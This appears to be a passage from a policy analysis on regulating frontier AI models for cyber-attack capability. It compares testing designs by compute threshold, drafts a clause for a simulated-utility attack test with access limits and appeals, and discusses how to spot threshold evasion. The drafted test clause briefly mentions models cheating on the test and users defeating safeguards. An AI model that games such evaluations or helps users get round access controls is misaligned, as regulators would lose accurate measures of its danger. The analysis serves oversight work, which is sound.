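
Design B tests every model above 10²⁵. It catches 0.9 × 6, or 5.4, dangerous models and misses 0.6. It wrongly flags 0.05 × 34, or 1.7, harmless ones. (The fractions are averages over many such populations.)

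Design C tests only the models above 10²⁶. It catches 4.5 dangerous models (0.9 × 5) and wrongly flags 0.35 harmless ones (0.05 × 7). It misses 1.5 dangerous models, made up of the 0.5 that the test fails to catch and the one below 10²⁶ that the regulator never tests.

| Design | Tests | Dangerous models caught | Harmless models controlled | Dangerous models missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: control all above 10²⁶ | 0 | 5 | 7 | 1 |
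| B: test all above 10²⁵ | 40 | 5.4 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| C: test all above 10²⁶ | 12 | 4.5 | 0.35 | 1.5 |

Design C would still miss one model even with a perfect test, because that model never reaches the laboratory.

Design B, however, depends heavily on how well the test clears harmless models. If the test uses a simulated network without defenders, it could easily clear only 80 percent of them. B would then wrongly flag 0.2 × 34 = 6.8 harmless models and control 12.2 models in total, of which 44 percent are dangerous. Design A controls 12, of which 42 percent are dangerous, without testing any. The regulator would have paid for 40 tests to get a list hardly better than one based on compute alone.

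### What a missed model has to cost

Compared with Design C, Design B requires 28 more tests, catches 0.9 more dangerous models and wrongly flags 1.35 more harmless ones. Let T be the cost of a test, F the cost of a false flag and M the cost of missing a dangerous model. Controls on a dangerous model also inconvenience its honest customers, so M is the damage minus that cost. Design B is better when:

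0.9M > 28T + 1.35F, or M > 31.1T + 1.5F

Suppose a test costs $1 million and a false flag costs $20 million (both figures are invented). Design B is better than C if a missed model costs more than about $61 million on average. With the weaker test, B wrongly flags 5.4 more harmless models than C does, and the break-even cost rises to about $151 million.

The figure for a false flag is at least realistic in size. The June 2026 export controls cut off access to two Anthropic models for 19 days, according to The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. A hypothetical model with sales of $400 million a year would lose about $21 million in that time.

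The next table adds up the tests, false flags and misses for each design, using the invented costs and the better test.

| Cost of one missed model | Design A | Design B | Design C |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $150 million | $80 million | $34 million |
| $100 million | $240 million | $134 million | $169 million |
| $1 billion | $1,140 million | $674 million | $1,519 million |

Design A is never the cheapest here, but it is cheaper than C when a miss costs more than $242 million, because the extra half a model that C misses then costs more than controlling seven harmless models.

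If a missed model could cause one attack with damage of $1 billion, the break-even cost of $61 million corresponds to a 6 percent chance of that attack. Anterola and colleagues' assumptions imply a figure of $7 million a year for critical infrastructure, which would favour C for a model in use for a year. But nobody knows the chance that an attempt succeeds to within a factor of ten. If it were 2 percent instead of 0.2 percent, the figure would be $72 million, which would favour B with the better test and C with the weaker one.

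David Sacks's objection that a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would burden small developers is essentially an argument for C over B. In the invented population, 27 of the 28 extra tests would be on harmless models. But who pays for testing can be decided separately from where testing starts. The government could pay for the extra tests, at a cost of $28 million, which would leave small developers with only the risk of a false flag.

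### Limiting use of a flagged model

The legislature could also limit how much of a flagged model each customer can use. As an invented example, suppose a customer who hasn't proved its identity and purpose may use 1 billion tokens a month. If an attack takes 100 million tokens, the customer can make ten attempts. If each attempt independently has a 1 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in a month is about 10 percent, compared with 95 percent for 300 attempts.

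This condition lowers the number of attempts per holder. It lowers a single attempt's chance of success only if that attempt needs more tokens than the limit allows, and it doesn't reduce the damage from a successful attack.

Identity checks reduce the number of holders instead. Anterola and colleagues assume that only 1 percent of low-skilled criminals would get past them, but nearly all state hackers would, by posing as legitimate customers. They also assume that other measures, including limits on use, would cut the remaining exposure roughly tenfold. These are guesses too, but they are a reason to give approved customers a higher limit rather than no limit, since some attackers will pass the check.

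Anterola and colleagues also provide a way to set a target for these controls:

allowed share of public exposure = acceptable harm ÷ expected harm with public access

If public access to a flagged model would cause $200 million of harm a year and the regulator accepts $10 million (both figures are invented), the controls have to cut exposure to 5 percent of what it would be under public access. Auditors could then measure how often false identities get through and how often users defeat the safeguards. Neither the controls nor the audits work if the developer publishes the model's parameters.

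### The clause

The legislature chooses Design B. In plain words, the clause reads:

1. Measure: A developer must notify the regulator before it trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. It must have the model tested before releasing it or letting it act on outside computer systems. The regulator may also order a test of a smaller model that matches a flagged one on public benchmarks.
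2. Test conditions: An independent laboratory gives the model 40 attempts to disable a simulated utility that has industrial controls and active defenders. The model's safeguards are off, and it may use the best available tools and 100 million tokens per attempt. If it cheats, the laboratory closes the shortcut and repeats the attempt. Eight successes flag the model, and the laboratory tells the regulator and developer within 72 hours.
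3. Duty: The developer of a flagged model must check customers' identities, limit unapproved customers to 1 billion tokens a month, and keep the parameters secure and unpublished. It must also monitor its own use of the model.
4. Appeal: The developer may see its results and ask a second laboratory for 40 more attempts within 14 days. The model stays flagged if it succeeds in at least 16 of the 80. The developer may then go to court, but the duties apply in the meantime.
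5. Review date: The regulator reviews the test every six months and the compute threshold every year.
6. Early review: The regulator starts a review within 30 days if a model below the compute threshold passes the test, if an unflagged model contributes to a serious attack or a near miss, if doubling the token budget raises a model's success rate by more than 10 percentage points, or if a quarter of flagged models win their appeals.

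The numbers of attempts and successes, the limit on use, the appeal period and the review figures are invented. The 72-hour deadline comes from Anthropic's draft, which applies it to evaluators who find an imminent risk. AISI used the 100-million-token budget for its simulated networks, and Anterola and colleagues propose it for a common test.

They would set a much lower pass mark. A model would need stronger safeguards as soon as its success rate was statistically distinguishable from zero, meaning that the lower confidence bound was above zero. With the statistical method they name, even one success in ten attempts gives a lower bound of about 0.25 percent, so in practice a single success would be enough, although they want to avoid a rule that depends on one lucky attempt.

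If the pass mark is eight successes in 40 attempts, a model with a true success rate of 10 percent has a 4 percent chance of being flagged, and one with a true rate of 30 percent has a 94 percent chance. This mark is suitable on the assumption that defenders respond to failed attacks. If attackers could keep trying freely, a 10 percent success rate would be dangerous, and the lower mark would be better.

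A binding common threshold would also treat companies alike. Anterola and colleagues note that in April 2026 OpenAI applied its High safeguards to GPT-5.5, which completed AISI's simulated attack on an office network in two of ten attempts. Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts in a later evaluation, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold to trigger a response.

The appeal adds new attempts to the old ones because a fresh test on its own would release too many dangerous models. If every flagged developer asked for a fresh test, and that test missed 10 percent of dangerous models, it would release about 0.5 of the 5.4 dangerous models that Design B had caught.

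Anthropic's draft would involve the court earlier, by requiring officials to ask a federal judge before they could suspend a model. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that safety advocates thought this would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that the company promised changes. A judge's prior approval makes more sense for a complete shutdown than for the clause's limits on access, which would do the developer less harm before a court could lift them.

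The six-month review reflects how quickly models improve. AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks they can complete doubles every 4.7 months, a 2.4-fold increase in six months. With a larger token budget, the trend for recent models was about 60 percent steeper, which is roughly a fourfold increase in six months. Both rates are uncertain because AISI had only six tasks that take a person eight hours or more.

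The compute threshold also goes out of date quickly. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treated 10²⁵ FLOP as the frontier, but by late 2026 it no longer was. A single release can justify an early review. Out-Law's *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review* reported that the rise of DeepSeek led EU policymakers to consider changing their threshold.

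### Signs that the unit is wrong

If many developers stop just below 10²⁵ FLOP, they may be designing models to avoid the test. In an invented example, 15 new models are within a factor of two of the threshold, with 12 below it and three above. If each model were equally likely to fall on either side, the chance of 12 or more falling below would be less than 2 percent. But smaller models are usually more common, so the regulator should compare this split with the split before the law.

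One model just below the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP doesn't show that its developer was trying to stay under it. DeepSeek's V4-Pro uses 49 billion parameters for each token, according to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*, and the data company Kili Technology puts the model's training data at 32 trillion tokens. The usual formula for training compute gives 6 × 49 billion × 32 trillion, or about 9.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek may have chosen that size for engineering reasons, and later training may have taken the total above the threshold.

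Harm from models below the threshold is a more serious sign. If those models used slightly less than 10²⁵ FLOP, the regulator may only need to lower the threshold. But if they range from 10²³ to 10²⁵ FLOP, training compute no longer separates dangerous models from harmless ones, and lowering the threshold would mostly add tests. The regulator could try to find such models before they do harm by borrowing a method from Epoch AI, which looks for undisclosed large models by searching public leaderboards for scores as high as those of known large models.

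A lack of harm from models above the threshold is harder to interpret. In the invented population, 34 of the 40 models are harmless, so most would cause no harm even if the threshold worked as intended. The flagged models may also cause no harm because the controls work. Test results are more informative. Of the invented models, 42 percent of those above 10²⁶ FLOP are dangerous, compared with 4 percent between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. If later tests found similar shares in both groups, training compute would no longer help much in choosing which models to test.

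The regulator can check this only if it also tests some models trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP. If it tested 30 of these at random and none passed, the share that could pass would probably be below 10 percent. If several passed, the regulator could keep the cyber test and the duties but use a cheap test of general ability, instead of compute, to choose which models to test.
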